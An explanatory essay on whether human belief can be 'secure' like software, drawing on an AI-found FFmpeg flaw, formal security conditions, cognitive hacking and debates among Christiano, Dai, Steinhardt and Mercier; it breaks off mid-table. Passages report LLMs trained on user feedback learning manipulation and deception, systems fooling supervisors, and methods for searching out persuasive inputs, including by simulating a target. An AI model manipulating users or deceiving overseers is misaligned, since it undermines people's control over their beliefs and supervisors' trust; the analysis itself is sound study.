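# Can human belief be made secure? The comparison between software security and resistance to manipulation

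## What "secure" means for software and for a person who reasons

Software security is the branch of computer science that deals with keeping programs behaving acceptably while someone tries to make them fail. Since about 2000, security specialists, military researchers and AI researchers have applied its ideas to human judgment. In this comparison, the messages and experiences that reach a person are like a program's inputs, and the person's beliefs and actions are like its outputs. A manipulator is like an attacker who searches for an input that produces a bad result. The question is whether a person, or a whole population, could be secure in the engineer's sense.

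Some writers hold that human judgment has exploitable flaws, as software does, and that a patient enough search would find them. Others hold that people are hard to manipulate. Critics of the comparison object that a mind has no specification, meaning no agreed statement of what it is supposed to do, so nobody can say when it has failed. The dispute uses terms from computer security, most of which can be explained with one flawed program.

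### A flaw that ordinary use never reveals

FFmpeg is a free software library that decodes video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Its specification is roughly to turn a valid file into the pictures it encodes, reject a damaged one, and never write outside the memory set aside for the job. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that a language model from the AI company Anthropic found in the small part of the library that handles the common H.264 format.

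A frame of H.264 video consists of 16-by-16-pixel blocks, which the format groups into slices. To smooth the picture, the decoder sometimes uses pixels from a neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number for every position in the frame. Before decoding starts, every entry is 65,535, which the programmers chose to mean "no slice here yet". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so its slice numbers stay far below 65,535.

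An attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so the last slice is number 65,535. When the decoder reaches a block of that slice at the left edge of the frame, it looks up the position to the block's left, which is outside the picture, and the table gives 65,535. Because the two numbers match, the decoder treats the nonexistent block as a real neighbor, writes outside its memory, and crashes.

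The clash between marker and slice number is the vulnerability, meaning a flaw that some input could turn into a failure. The crafted frame is an exploit if it produces the failure the attacker wants. A crash is enough for an attacker who only wants to knock a video service offline, but not for one who wants to take over the machine, and Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to use for a takeover. What counts as an exploit therefore depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they know, what they can send and what they can spend. An exploit can also be a series of inputs. The same AI model broke into the FreeBSD operating system with an attack spread over several network packets.

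FFmpeg's testers had tested it carefully with fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. The flaw goes back to code from 2003 and became a vulnerability in a 2010 rewrite, but no fuzzer or human reviewer caught it for sixteen years. Suppose that one random file in a billion triggers the crash. A million random tests will then all pass with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9 percent. A million passes show that files of the tested kind very probably fail less often than three times in a million. That is reassuring for users whose videos reach the decoder by chance, but it doesn't protect them from an attacker who reads the source code, notices the marker, and builds a file that triggers the crash.

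*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a founding text of the field, calls security "a negative kind of requirement". The system must prevent every unauthorized use, and to prove that it does, its designers must show that they have anticipated every threat. Normal use will not reveal the flaws, because normal users do not try the improper paths.

Security specialists therefore habitually ask how a thing could be made to fail. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), illustrates this with a toy ant farm, which came with a card that the buyer filled in with an address so that the company could mail the ants. A friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, while Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named. Finding holes one at a time never shows that none are left.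 Drawing on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, abramdemski explains in *Security Mindset* (2022) that a secure system needs a positive argument that rests on a few near-certain assumptions and ends in a meaningful guarantee. Such an argument is easy to make for the FFmpeg flaw. If the decoder rejects any frame with more than 65,535 slices, no slice number can equal the marker, whatever else the file contains. It is much harder to make for a whole system, and determined searching keeps finding flaws that testing missed. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects to their maintainers.

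### Safety and usefulness

A decoder that rejected every file would never write outside its memory, but it would be worthless. The standard way to explain why is to distinguish safety from liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally define a safety property as a requirement that some bad thing does not happen while a program runs. A liveness property, or usefulness requirement, is that some good thing does happen. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *Liveness*, gives the classic example of meeting the first kind of requirement without the second. Two programs that share a printer and must never use it at the same time satisfy that rule if neither ever prints.

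Alpern and Schneider showed how to split a property of a program's behavior into a safety part, what must never happen, and a liveness part, what must eventually happen. A specification that lists only forbidden outcomes is therefore usually incomplete. Saltzer and Schroeder had already included some of what it leaves out in their definition of security. They counted unauthorized denial of use as a violation, along with unauthorized release and modification of information, and someone who crashes or jams a system is denying its use.

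The same gap exists for people. Someone who accepts no argument from anyone will never fall for a swindle, but will also never learn from a doctor that two medicines are dangerous together. Failing to learn is harder to detect than being swindled. Lamport notes that a safety property is violated at a definite point, so an observer can identify when a victim sent the money. A failure to learn has no such moment because, as the newsletter Computer Things observes of programs, the good thing could still happen later. Anyone who claims to have made people harder to fool therefore also has to show that those people still believe what deserves belief.

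### Three conditions for a secure reasoner

A security condition states what a system must never do, whatever input an attacker chooses. Three such conditions together describe what secure human reasoning would require. All three concern bad inputs, which are messages or experiences that lead a person to judge badly by standards that the person would endorse. Let X be the set of inputs that the attacker can send, and let x be any one of them, whether a single sentence or a year of conversation.

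**No bad argument raises belief beyond what it supports.** A bad argument, in this sense, is one that persuades the hearer more than it supports its conclusion, whether it fails as a deduction or as evidence. Let B(c) be how strongly a person believes a claim c beforehand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bₓ(c) how strongly they believe it after x. Let Sₓ(c) be the strength of belief that x justifies, given everything else the person knows. The condition is that, for every x in X and every claim c,

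Bₓ(c) ≤ max{B(c), Sₓ(c)}.

If someone gives a probability of 0.10 to the claim that a supplement prevents colds, and a neighbor's anecdote justifies a rise to 0.12, then a rise to 0.60 breaks the condition. The condition also applies to the denial of a claim, so an argument that produces more doubt than it justifies breaks it too. Together, these requirements mean that a belief must end up between its starting point and the justified level. A person whose beliefs never move meets them for every possible input, like the decoder that rejects every file. The matching usefulness requirement is that Bₓ(c) should be close to Sₓ(c).

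Sₓ(c) serves the same purpose as a software specification, and it measures support rather than truth. A skillful forgery from a normally reliable source can justify a high degree of belief in something false. A person fooled by it is wrong about the world but has not broken this condition.

**No input leads to a harmful state.** Let H be the set of mental states that are bad for the person, and let σ(x) be the state the person is in after x. The requirement is that σ(x) lies outside H for every x in X. In FFmpeg, the corresponding failure is a crash, which is a bad state of the decoder rather than a wrong picture. An input can violate this requirement without containing an argument or a falsehood. A stream of accurate reports of disasters, chosen to wear someone down, might leave them in such despair that they can no longer act. Harm has to be judged by the standard the person held before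 entering the state, because some states change that standard. A recruit to an abusive sect may sincerely approve of a life they would earlier have dreaded.

**No single input makes a large share of a population make the same mistake.** Let Eₓ be the share that makes the same mistake because of input x, and let θ be the largest share the population can tolerate, say one tenth. The condition is Eₓ ≤ θ for every x in X.

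This last condition describes a group, and checking each member separately can't settle whether the group meets it. Suppose each of a hundred people can be fooled by exactly one message. If that message is different for each person, every member fails the first condition, but the group meets this one because no message fools more than one person. If the message is the same for all of them, each person is as flawed as before, but one message fools everybody. A group can also fail when its members reason faultlessly. If a hundred such people depend on one newspaper, a convincing forgery planted in it will mislead them all.

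Variety makes it more expensive to mislead a whole group, but it does not remove the weaknesses. An attacker free to write a hundred different messages could still mislead a varied group of a hundred people one at a time. If discovering a weakness costs $1,000, fooling everyone costs about $1,000 when they all share the same weakness and about $100,000 when each person has a different one. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a related principle for computers, "least common mechanism", under which designers minimize the machinery on which all users depend.

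Each condition so far is absolute, meaning that no input in X may break it. One counterexample refutes an absolute claim, and no number of resisted messages can establish it. Engineers more often work with a graded claim, under which a breaking input may exist but the attacker lacks the resources to find it. This requires C > M, where C is the amount of resources the attacker should expect to use before finding such an input and M is the amount the attacker has. For the first condition, the breaking input is an argument that overpersuades the person; for the second, an input that brings on a harmful state; for the third, a single message that misleads more than the share θ. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a graded measure of this kind for human judgment.

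The idea goes back to what Saltzer and Schroeder call the work factor, the effort needed to get around a protection compared with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An intruder typing one guess by hand every ten seconds would need more than seven weeks without a break to try them all. A computer testing a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

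The cost of finding a flaw is the cost of the whole search, including the attempts that fail. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, that allowed an outsider to crash machines over the network. The model run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The thousand runs together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Likewise, the cost of writing a scam letter that worked is a poor guide to the cost of finding out which letter would work.

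Carlini and colleagues give a modern version of the password example. An earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with the newer model, it succeeded 181 times. The same code had become less secure because the attacker was stronger. Similarly, a person who has resisted the persuaders they have met so far might not resist a stronger one, although this possibility does not show that a stronger persuader exists.

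One can estimate how long it would take to guess a password by counting the possibilities. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many protections allow no such calculation, because an attacker defeats them by searching for an error, and it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long that search will take. Human judgment surely has the same problem. Nobody has a list of all persuasive messages, so an estimate of C has to come from attempts to find them.

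### From "semantic attacks" to "cognitive security"

Specialists began to apply the vocabulary to people in earnest after a fraud in 2000. On August 25, Internet Wire, a service that distributes press releases, received a forged release in the name of Emulex, a technology company, saying that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the release without checking it, several financial news services passed it on, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43 before the hoax came to light. Schneier (2000) took the case as a sign of a third wave of network attacks. The first wave was physical, against wires and machines, and the second was syntactic, against the logic of programs. The third was semantic, against the way people assign meaning to what they read. Schneier concluded that "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people."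 He credited the three-way division to Martin Libicki, a writer on the future of warfare.

The Emulex hoax clearly failed the third condition, because a single input caused many errors at once. It is less clear whether it failed the first, since an investor with good reason to trust the news services may have believed no more than the evidence supported. Schneier thought computers were more vulnerable than people. The investors who lost most had left automatic orders to sell, and a computer cannot ask for the corroboration that people have learned to expect.

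George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson of Dartmouth College gave such attacks another name in their 2002 article *Cognitive hacking*. Their longer treatment, *Cognitive Hacking* (2003), contrasts autonomous attacks, which run entirely inside computers and networks, with cognitive attacks, which succeed only if a human user changes their behavior. They point out that the traditional definition of security, with its three kinds of unauthorized act, does not cover cognitive attacks well. For example, a fraudster can post lies on their own website without breaking into any computer.

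They acknowledge that a wider definition creates a difficulty, because education also sets out to change how people see the world, and the line between advertising and fraud is hard to draw. They quote the computer scientist Carl Landwehr, who warned in 1981 that it is meaningless to ask whether a particular computer is secure without a precise definition of security. The warning applies even more to minds, for which nobody has written down such a definition.

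In a shorter paper, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, in *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, offer a small mathematical model of how a careful reasoner can come to grief. A gambler bets on a race between two horses. Horse i wins with probability pᵢ and pays oᵢ dollars for each dollar bet, and the gambler stakes a fraction bᵢ of their wealth on it. Over many races wealth grows at the rate

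W = p₁ log(b₁o₁) + p₂ log(b₂o₂),

and the best policy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities, so that bᵢ = pᵢ. An attacker who knows that the gambler follows this policy can predict every bet, and can work out which false figure would do the most to make the game look attractive. Take an even race in which each horse pays two dollars for one. A gambler who knows the truth bets half on each horse and neither gains nor loses. One who has been led to think that the first horse wins 80 percent of the time bets 80 percent on it, and expects to grow richer by about 21 percent a race. Over a long series they will in fact grow poorer by 20 percent a race. There is nothing wrong with the gambler's rule, and its very regularity is what makes the bets predictable.

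The common label today is "cognitive security", but it has no settled meaning. In the review *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) find the term mostly in military settings. A laboratory at West Point, the US Army's academy, uses it for keeping decisions rational under adversarial conditions, and a NATO command has a similar concept, "cognitive resilience". Other researchers mean a capacity to detect and counter hostile information, and a few mean something about computers rather than people. The reviewers complain that such definitions have little connection to anything measurable, so nobody can tell how secure a given group of people is. The phrase has also reached public debate. Vrije Universiteit Brussel reported in 2026 that Vincent Ginis, a professor there, and Sam Klein were calling for a coalition to protect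 cognitive security like the one already formed to protect software.

In *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, the same research group (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then proposed its own definition of cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on constructive, true information over other information in reaching judgments and decisions that fit the truth. One merit of this definition is that it requires people to use good information as well as resist bad, so a person who believes nothing scores badly. Another is that experimenters can observe the behavior it covers: how well people tell true from false, what they do, and what they pass on to others. The last two need to be measured separately from the first, since the 2025 review cites a study in which people knowingly shared 16 percent of the headlines they had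 identified as false. Like the graded conditions, the definition is a matter of degree, but it concerns how well people do with the information in front of them, not how many resources an attacker would need to make them do badly.

*Intro to Reality Pentesting* (2026), by K. Melton, writing as cptkj, is the most literal version of the comparison and one of the newest. Melton proposes applying penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, to human perception, and divides perception into five layers named after parts of a computer system.

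| Layer | What Melton places there | An attack at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory Interface | The senses, together with the speech and behavior that a person gives off | A cloned voice or a faked video |
| NeuroCompiler | Fast, automatic interpretation before conscious awareness | Misdirection of the kind stage magicians use |
| Mind Kernel | Beliefs, memories, identity and emotional makeup | Damage to the way a person forms beliefs, after which they reject true information |
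| Mesh | The shared assumptions of a connected group | Shaping what the five most trusted people in an organization read, over 18 months |
| Cultural Substrate | A civilization's myths and deepest assumptions | Slow changes in what people regard as legitimate authority |

The first three layers belong to an individual and the last two to groups, so the scheme can cover shared errors that a list of personal biases would miss. It identifies where attacks might occur, but not what must never happen at each layer. Melton offers it as a first proposal, without experiments. Schneier (2026) called the parallels with computer systems fascinating in a post about the scheme, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*. One reader replied that comparisons between brains and computers tend to confuse more than they clarify, and another pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist.

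Melton acknowledges that the parallel has limits. A company can repair thousands of machines overnight, whereas changing how a person thinks may mean changing their habits, their reading and the people they spend time with. There is no agreed scale for scoring mental weaknesses, as there is for software flaws, and no accepted way to get consent for a test that works only if the subject does not expect it. Heavy-handed training against manipulation can also leave people distrustful of everything, which is again a failure of usefulness. Finally, when someone holds a harmful false belief, neither they nor an investigator has a record showing whether they arrived at it unaided, absorbed it from their surroundings or received it from a deliberate campaign.

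## The case that human judgment can be exploited like software

The view that a patient enough search would find flaws in human judgment does not assume that people are gullible. Paul Christiano came to this view through a problem in AI training. A system that learns to win a person's approval, or to imitate them, may inherit their weaknesses. Training that pushes hard enough for approval will tend to find inputs that win it for bad reasons.

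Christiano measures the security of a policy (a settled way of responding to inputs) by how hard it is to find an input on which the policy behaves badly. Christiano admits that "behaves badly" is a slippery phrase, but it means roughly failing to do even approximately what one wants. The difficulty of finding a bad input can vary even when the share of bad inputs is the same. Suppose two people each behave badly on only one of a trillion possible messages. A swindler will probably never hit on the first person's message if it is a meaningless string of letters, but may try the second person's on the first day if it is a plea from a daughter in trouble. The difficulty also depends on who is searching, since a message that a stranger could hardly guess may be obvious to a husband or wife.

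Christiano counts people as relatively secure by this measure, because other people cannot reliably exploit them. The worry is an attacker who is better than people at searching for ways to exploit them.

### Three kinds of vulnerability

The simplest vulnerability Christiano describes is a phrase that triggers failure. In a made-up example, an agent fails whenever it sees or even thinks of the words "not playing solitaire". The nearest everyday case may be a recovering gambler who relapses after seeing the words "free bet" on a phone. The words give no reason to gamble, and the gambler may know why a betting company sent them.

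An unreasonably compelling argument persuades through its content. Christiano's test is whether people who fully understood how they had evaluated the argument would still think it should have persuaded them. For example, a shop assistant might point out that repairing a printer costs $150 and a warranty only $40. The customer compares the two prices and buys the warranty, but later realizes they never asked how often printers break. If one in ten does, the $40 warranty saves $15 on average.

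Other judgments have no steps to check. People often answer a question within seconds and can't explain why. An attacker could therefore choose an intuition because it is unreliable and build a case that depends on it. For example, a homeowner might carefully check two builders' prices, references and contracts, then pick the one who seems honest. A swindler with good paperwork could get the job just by seeming honest. K. Melton, whom Schneier quotes, says most successful attacks on people happen at about this stage, in a layer Melton calls the NeuroCompiler.

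Christiano hoped to make all three harder to exploit by splitting an input into small pieces, so that nobody has to judge it whole.

### Rare bugs or a small safe region

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, came to think that "humans probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, with a great deal of bad behavior all around it. Dai had earlier held roughly the view that flaws like these are rare exceptions in a mind that otherwise works well.

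Dai argues from a comparison with machine learning. A program that labels ordinary photographs correctly may mislabel one that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. The program may also fail on scenes unlike those it learned from. Dai thinks a human being is partly a collection of similar learned parts, which nobody designed with much foresight, and sees no reason why human values would be free of the same problems.

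The two pictures lead to different predictions:

| | Rare bugs | Small safe region |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations, with no attacker | Judgment mostly holds up | Serious errors become common |
| A slightly altered version of a bad input | Usually harmless | Usually still harmful |
| Repairing the known flaws | Leaves steadily fewer | Makes little difference |

Evidence from ordinary life cannot show which view is right, because both predict good judgment there. Someone who makes one serious mistake per thousand everyday decisions might make either one or two per thousand in very strange situations or several hundred.

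If Dai is right, people could be harmed even if no one tried to manipulate them. An AI system that tried to help might give people power faster than they could develop morally. It might offer them something far more addictive than today's video games, or answer a request for moral advice with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even trying to find out what people most want could turn into a search for inputs on which their values break down.

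Dai supports this by analogy rather than measurement. The human cases Dai mentions, such as cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism, show that people can find bad inputs for other people, which is consistent with both pictures. Christiano agreed that such inputs exist but thought that the details of the problem and the available remedies differed considerably from those in machine learning. Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that explicit reasoning should often let people notice such inputs. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, and doubted that the check would withstand a search for bad inputs much stronger than human manipulators can manage.

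### Why the number of attempts matters

Let p be the chance that one draft of a bad argument convinces a given person, and let n be the number of drafts. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this comes to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An attacker needs only 69 drafts for an even chance of fooling someone who resists 99 bad arguments out of 100. A 95 percent chance takes about 3/p drafts. If only one draft in a million would work, the attacker needs about three million, which is far too many for a human writer but not for a language model.

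The calculation depends heavily on each draft succeeding or failing independently of the others. Suppose every draft convinces the same one person in a hundred and nobody else. Then 300 drafts have the same 1 percent chance as a single draft against someone picked at random. People also grow suspicious. If the first draft has a 1 percent chance of working and each failure halves the chance for the next, the attacker's total chance never rises above about 2 percent. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relates a similar objection from a friend of its author, that a copy of FreeBSD can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas people adapt to new exploits and society pushes back.

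An attacker can get around a suspicious target by trying each draft on someone new. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being convinced, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of convincing at least one person in 300. Much of the internet already works this way. Ginis and Klein, in a De Standaard article summarized by Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describe clickbait, scams and large-scale A/B testing (showing different versions to different users and keeping whichever does best) as brute-force attacks on the mind. They compare these methods to guessing a password, because the attackers learn what works without deeply understanding how people think.

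To reach one particular person, the attacker needs either repeated access or an accurate model of them. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that anyone who could simulate a person well could test many arguments on the simulation. The real target would then see only the argument that worked best and have no failed attempts to learn from. But the simulation has to be accurate. If an argument that convinces the simulation has a 30 percent chance of convincing the person, a search with a 95 percent chance of success on the simulation has only about a 29 percent chance of convincing the person. A long search can also reduce the attacker's chances by selecting arguments that exploit mistakes in the simulation rather than weaknesses in the person.

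The formula treats every draft as a blind guess, so it also leaves out the advantage an adaptive attacker gains by observing what failed and changing the next attempt. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 trials. A listener who hesitates, or who objects to one step of an argument and lets the others pass, may give the attacker the same kind of partial information.

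Dai thinks this favors attack over defense. An attacker can easily check whether the target has adopted the desired value, so an AI system can learn from the results. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but also the person's moral development.

Ordinary training can carry out such a search even if nobody intends it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that language models trained to earn approval from simulated users learned manipulative behavior even when only 2 percent of those users were vulnerable to it.

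### How strong an attacker to plan for

Nobody can be secure against an attacker of unlimited ability, so a defender has to decide how capable an attacker to guard against. Christiano and Dai disagreed about where to set that limit while discussing whether keeping AI systems under human control is essentially a security problem. Christiano thought it was, but Dai hoped it was not, because if it were, a solution would have to withstand inputs chosen by an adversary.

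Christiano proposed planning for adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A much smarter adversary could always find some way in, such as breaking into the building. But ordinary software flaws are troubling because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

Dai could not see how this limit made the problem easier. Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove it secure, but a proof can't use the limit unless somebody first defines "no smarter than the best available AI" mathematically. The other is to find and repair the flaws before the attacker finds them, but this fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders, because that attacker will find flaws they missed.

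Christiano replied that the only viable option was adversarial training, in which red teams search for inputs that make a system fail and the system learns from those failures. Dai objected that this would fix only the kinds of flaw the red team was able to find. A human judge would also have to tell the red team which results counted as catastrophic, and a capable enough attacker could cause catastrophes that the judge would not recognize. Christiano claimed to have only a plausible approach, which was to keep making bad inputs harder to find until they were exponentially rare.

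Dai's last objection is especially hard to answer when the system being tested is a person. Engineers testing a video decoder can see it crash, but someone testing human judgment has to use human judgment to decide when it has failed, and may share the flaw. Christiano's limit also changes, because every improvement in the best available AI raises the standard a person has to meet.

### Steinhardt's warning

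In May 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* that the standard is already rising. He defines cognitive security as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. People could lose that control, he says, if AI systems became very good at persuading them of arbitrary positions, led them to lose touch with reality, or became very effective at blackmail and at producing convincing false information.

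Steinhardt acknowledges that many of the present harms fall on people who were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental health problems. But a typical finance professional at Arup, an engineering company, sent $25.6 million to scammers who used faked video to impersonate the finance chief and other staff on a call. A well-respected investor in OpenAI also appears to have developed delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Steinhardt expects more and more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, and "in the worst case, everyone".

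These cases support different parts of the argument. The Arup employee trusted what looked and sounded like several colleagues, which may have been reasonable, so the fraud may reveal more about the company's payment rules than about a flaw in anyone's reasoning. The delusions are closer to the harmful states in the second security condition. They show that some people without an obvious weakness can enter such a state, but not how large a share of people could, so the claim that everyone could is a forecast.

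Steinhardt's earlier essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* argued that if a capability would help a system do better in training, it will probably emerge in time, even if there is little sign of it now. One such capability was fooling human supervisors instead of doing the intended task. Steinhardt adds that governments, advertisers and AI developers have incentives to exploit whatever weaknesses AI uncovers. AI systems also have a huge number of conversations in which to practice. By Steinhardt's estimate, 2.5 billion chatbot messages of ten words each contain as many words as one person speaks in 4,500 years.

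One commenter on Steinhardt's post objected to the definition on the grounds that people have never controlled their beliefs, only influenced them, alongside mentors, friends and advertisers. If so, anyone forecasting a loss of control needs to say how much influence people have now and how much they stand to lose. Steinhardt wants researchers to measure AI's effects on simulated people and check the results in large studies of real ones. Another commenter pointed out that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also be good for finding ways to influence them. Someone replied in the same discussion that a company with many users gains little from a simulation, at least for short-term effects, because it can already experiment on its users.

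### Combining the best human persuaders

Another argument does not depend on any undiscovered weakness in the mind. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asks how an advanced AI could fail to be considerably more persuasive than any human with similar tools, even if it had only the skills that many different people already have and the ability to process far more information much faster.

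Suppose ten gifted persuaders can each win over 10 percent of an audience. If each wins over a different tenth, a system that had mastered all ten approaches and could match each person to the right one could win over everyone. If their successes overlap only by chance, the system could win over 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten win over the same easily persuaded tenth, combining their approaches adds nothing. The argument therefore depends on how much people differ in what persuades them, and on whether the system can detect those differences.

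The argument also assumes that persuaders' skills can be transferred to an AI. Some persuaders succeed partly because of their looks, their reputation or their place in a group, and a chatbot cannot simply copy those. Mowshowitz answers that an AI could, at worst, give a suitable person an earpiece and tell them what to do. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raises the more basic doubt that evolution may have brought humans closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading others has long helped people survive and have children.

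*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled and highly motivated people. But a system can beat every human persuader and still fail to persuade most of its audience. If the best human persuades 10 percent of listeners and the AI persuades 15 percent, the AI is superhuman, but 85 percent of its listeners remain unpersuaded.

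## The case that people are hard to manipulate

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and like-minded researchers argue that people routinely check what others tell them, and that these checks work well enough to make manipulation hard. On this view, it is unsurprising that most of an audience resists even the best persuader. People can still often be wrong, because someone who checks new claims against mistaken beliefs will reject some true ones. The philosopher Dan Williams, interviewed in Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, thinks many misperceptions persist because people are too suspicious of reliable sources.

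### Why listeners had to be careful

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which Mercier co-wrote, starts from a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on listeners, which a falsehood may do better than the truth. If speakers misled listeners too often, listeners would gain by ignoring them, and speakers would have no reason to talk. Vervet and rhesus monkeys, for example, do not act on alarm calls from an individual that has raised a series of false alarms. Since people do talk all the time, Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners judge whom to trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. They infer that the ability to check messages evolved together with the ability to send them.

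Suppose a listener gains 1 unit from believing a true message and loses 4 from believing a lie. A listener who believes everything comes out ahead only if fewer than 20 percent of messages are lies. One who rejects 90 percent of lies and 10 percent of true messages comes out ahead until lies reach about 69 percent.

However, the careful listener still believes one lie in ten. Evolution could favor that listener even if a patient liar could find a lie that works every time. The argument therefore supports a claim about how well listeners do on average against ordinary speakers, while the security conditions are about the worst message an attacker can find.

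### How people check what they hear

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks by which people judge whether to believe what others tell them. Sperber and colleagues think these checks run alongside comprehension. To understand a remark, a listener works out what would follow if it were true, and this brings related beliefs to mind. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you notice a clash because you know that medical training takes many years. The check takes little effort because it uses beliefs you already needed to understand the remark. For the same reason, you may accept a false claim if the belief that contradicts it does not come to mind.

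You can now doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, and the choice depends partly on how reliable Lucy is. A reliable source knows the facts and is willing to share them honestly, and both can vary with the situation. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a friend who is reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and who mean well, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information. A speaker's record and interests are a better guide than their manner, because even trained adults are bad at detecting lies from manner, and adults do badly even when the liar is three years old.

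A speaker can still offer reasons to a listener who does not trust them. In another of the paper's examples, Andy tells Barbara he doubts that their friend Steve has a girlfriend, and she replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy may come to agree without relying on Barbara's opinion if he accepts that the visits took place and sees why they suggest a girlfriend. Sperber and Mercier think reasoning exists mainly for such exchanges, so that speakers can convince wary listeners and listeners can tell good arguments from bad. This would explain why people mostly look for reasons that support their own side. The bias does little harm when people who disagree examine each other's arguments, but like-minded groups often talk themselves into more extreme views.

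The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had concluded instead that people first believe what they hear and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. They showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered more, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. People may not bother to check what seems irrelevant. If so, an attacker could plant a claim while it seems unimportant and use it later.

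Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions rather speculative. They are also much less confident that people's checks on what they hear work across whole populations than in conversations. When ten friends repeat a rumor, each seems to add support, although all ten may have heard it from the same stranger. People may notice the shared source if the friends are in the same room, but rarely when the rumor has spread across a country. The checks therefore offer only weak protection against shared errors.

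### Why mass persuasion usually fails

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the evidence from psychology and social science against the view, dating back to ancient Greece, that people are strongly gullible. Mercier brought the case to a general audience in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that attempts to persuade the masses nearly always fail. According to an UnHerd article based on a conversation with Mercier, Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches failed to win over most Germans, and even vocal believers in a flat earth keep that belief apart from the rest of their lives.

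Companies would hardly pay for advertising if it never worked, but Mercier argues that its success doesn't show people are gullible. In a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, he points out that many advertised products are almost identical. A shopper who picks one toothpaste over another because of a pleasant advertisement loses nothing, while the company may gain a great deal. The reviewer agrees that this is not gullibility but objects that responding to such small cues still gives a manipulator something to exploit. The objection is fair, because the same habit could be expensive if someone used those cues to sell loans.

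There are also people whose beliefs harm them. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer discusses a community of believers that does not welcome dissenters and is wary even of neutral observers. He asks how normally vigilant people come to behave so recklessly. Such groups are compatible with Mercier's claim about mass persuasion, because a message that fails to persuade 99 people in 100 can still ruin the life of the one who believes it.

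Williams largely shares Mercier's view. He told Hear This Idea that people reject a claim unless it fits what they already believe, comes with a persuasive argument, or comes from someone they have reason to trust. Trust takes time to build, and speakers lose it when they are found to have lied. Flooding the internet with falsehoods therefore achieves little by itself. Much one-sided content reaches people who were already looking for reasons to believe it.

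### What campaign experiments show

The most careful measurements come from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits, television and online advertising. In most of them, researchers chose at random which voters or areas a campaign would contact and compared them with the rest. Rival campaigns did not know who had been chosen, so their responses could not have canceled out a real effect.

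Kalla and Broockman added nine studies of their own with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In the studies that were experiments, voters first answered an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then gave each voter who came to the door either a political message or a placebo message, and those voters received a second survey. This let the researchers compare people who had all answered the door and differed only in which message they heard.

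| Kind of contact | Average effect on the vote, in percentage points | 95 percent interval |
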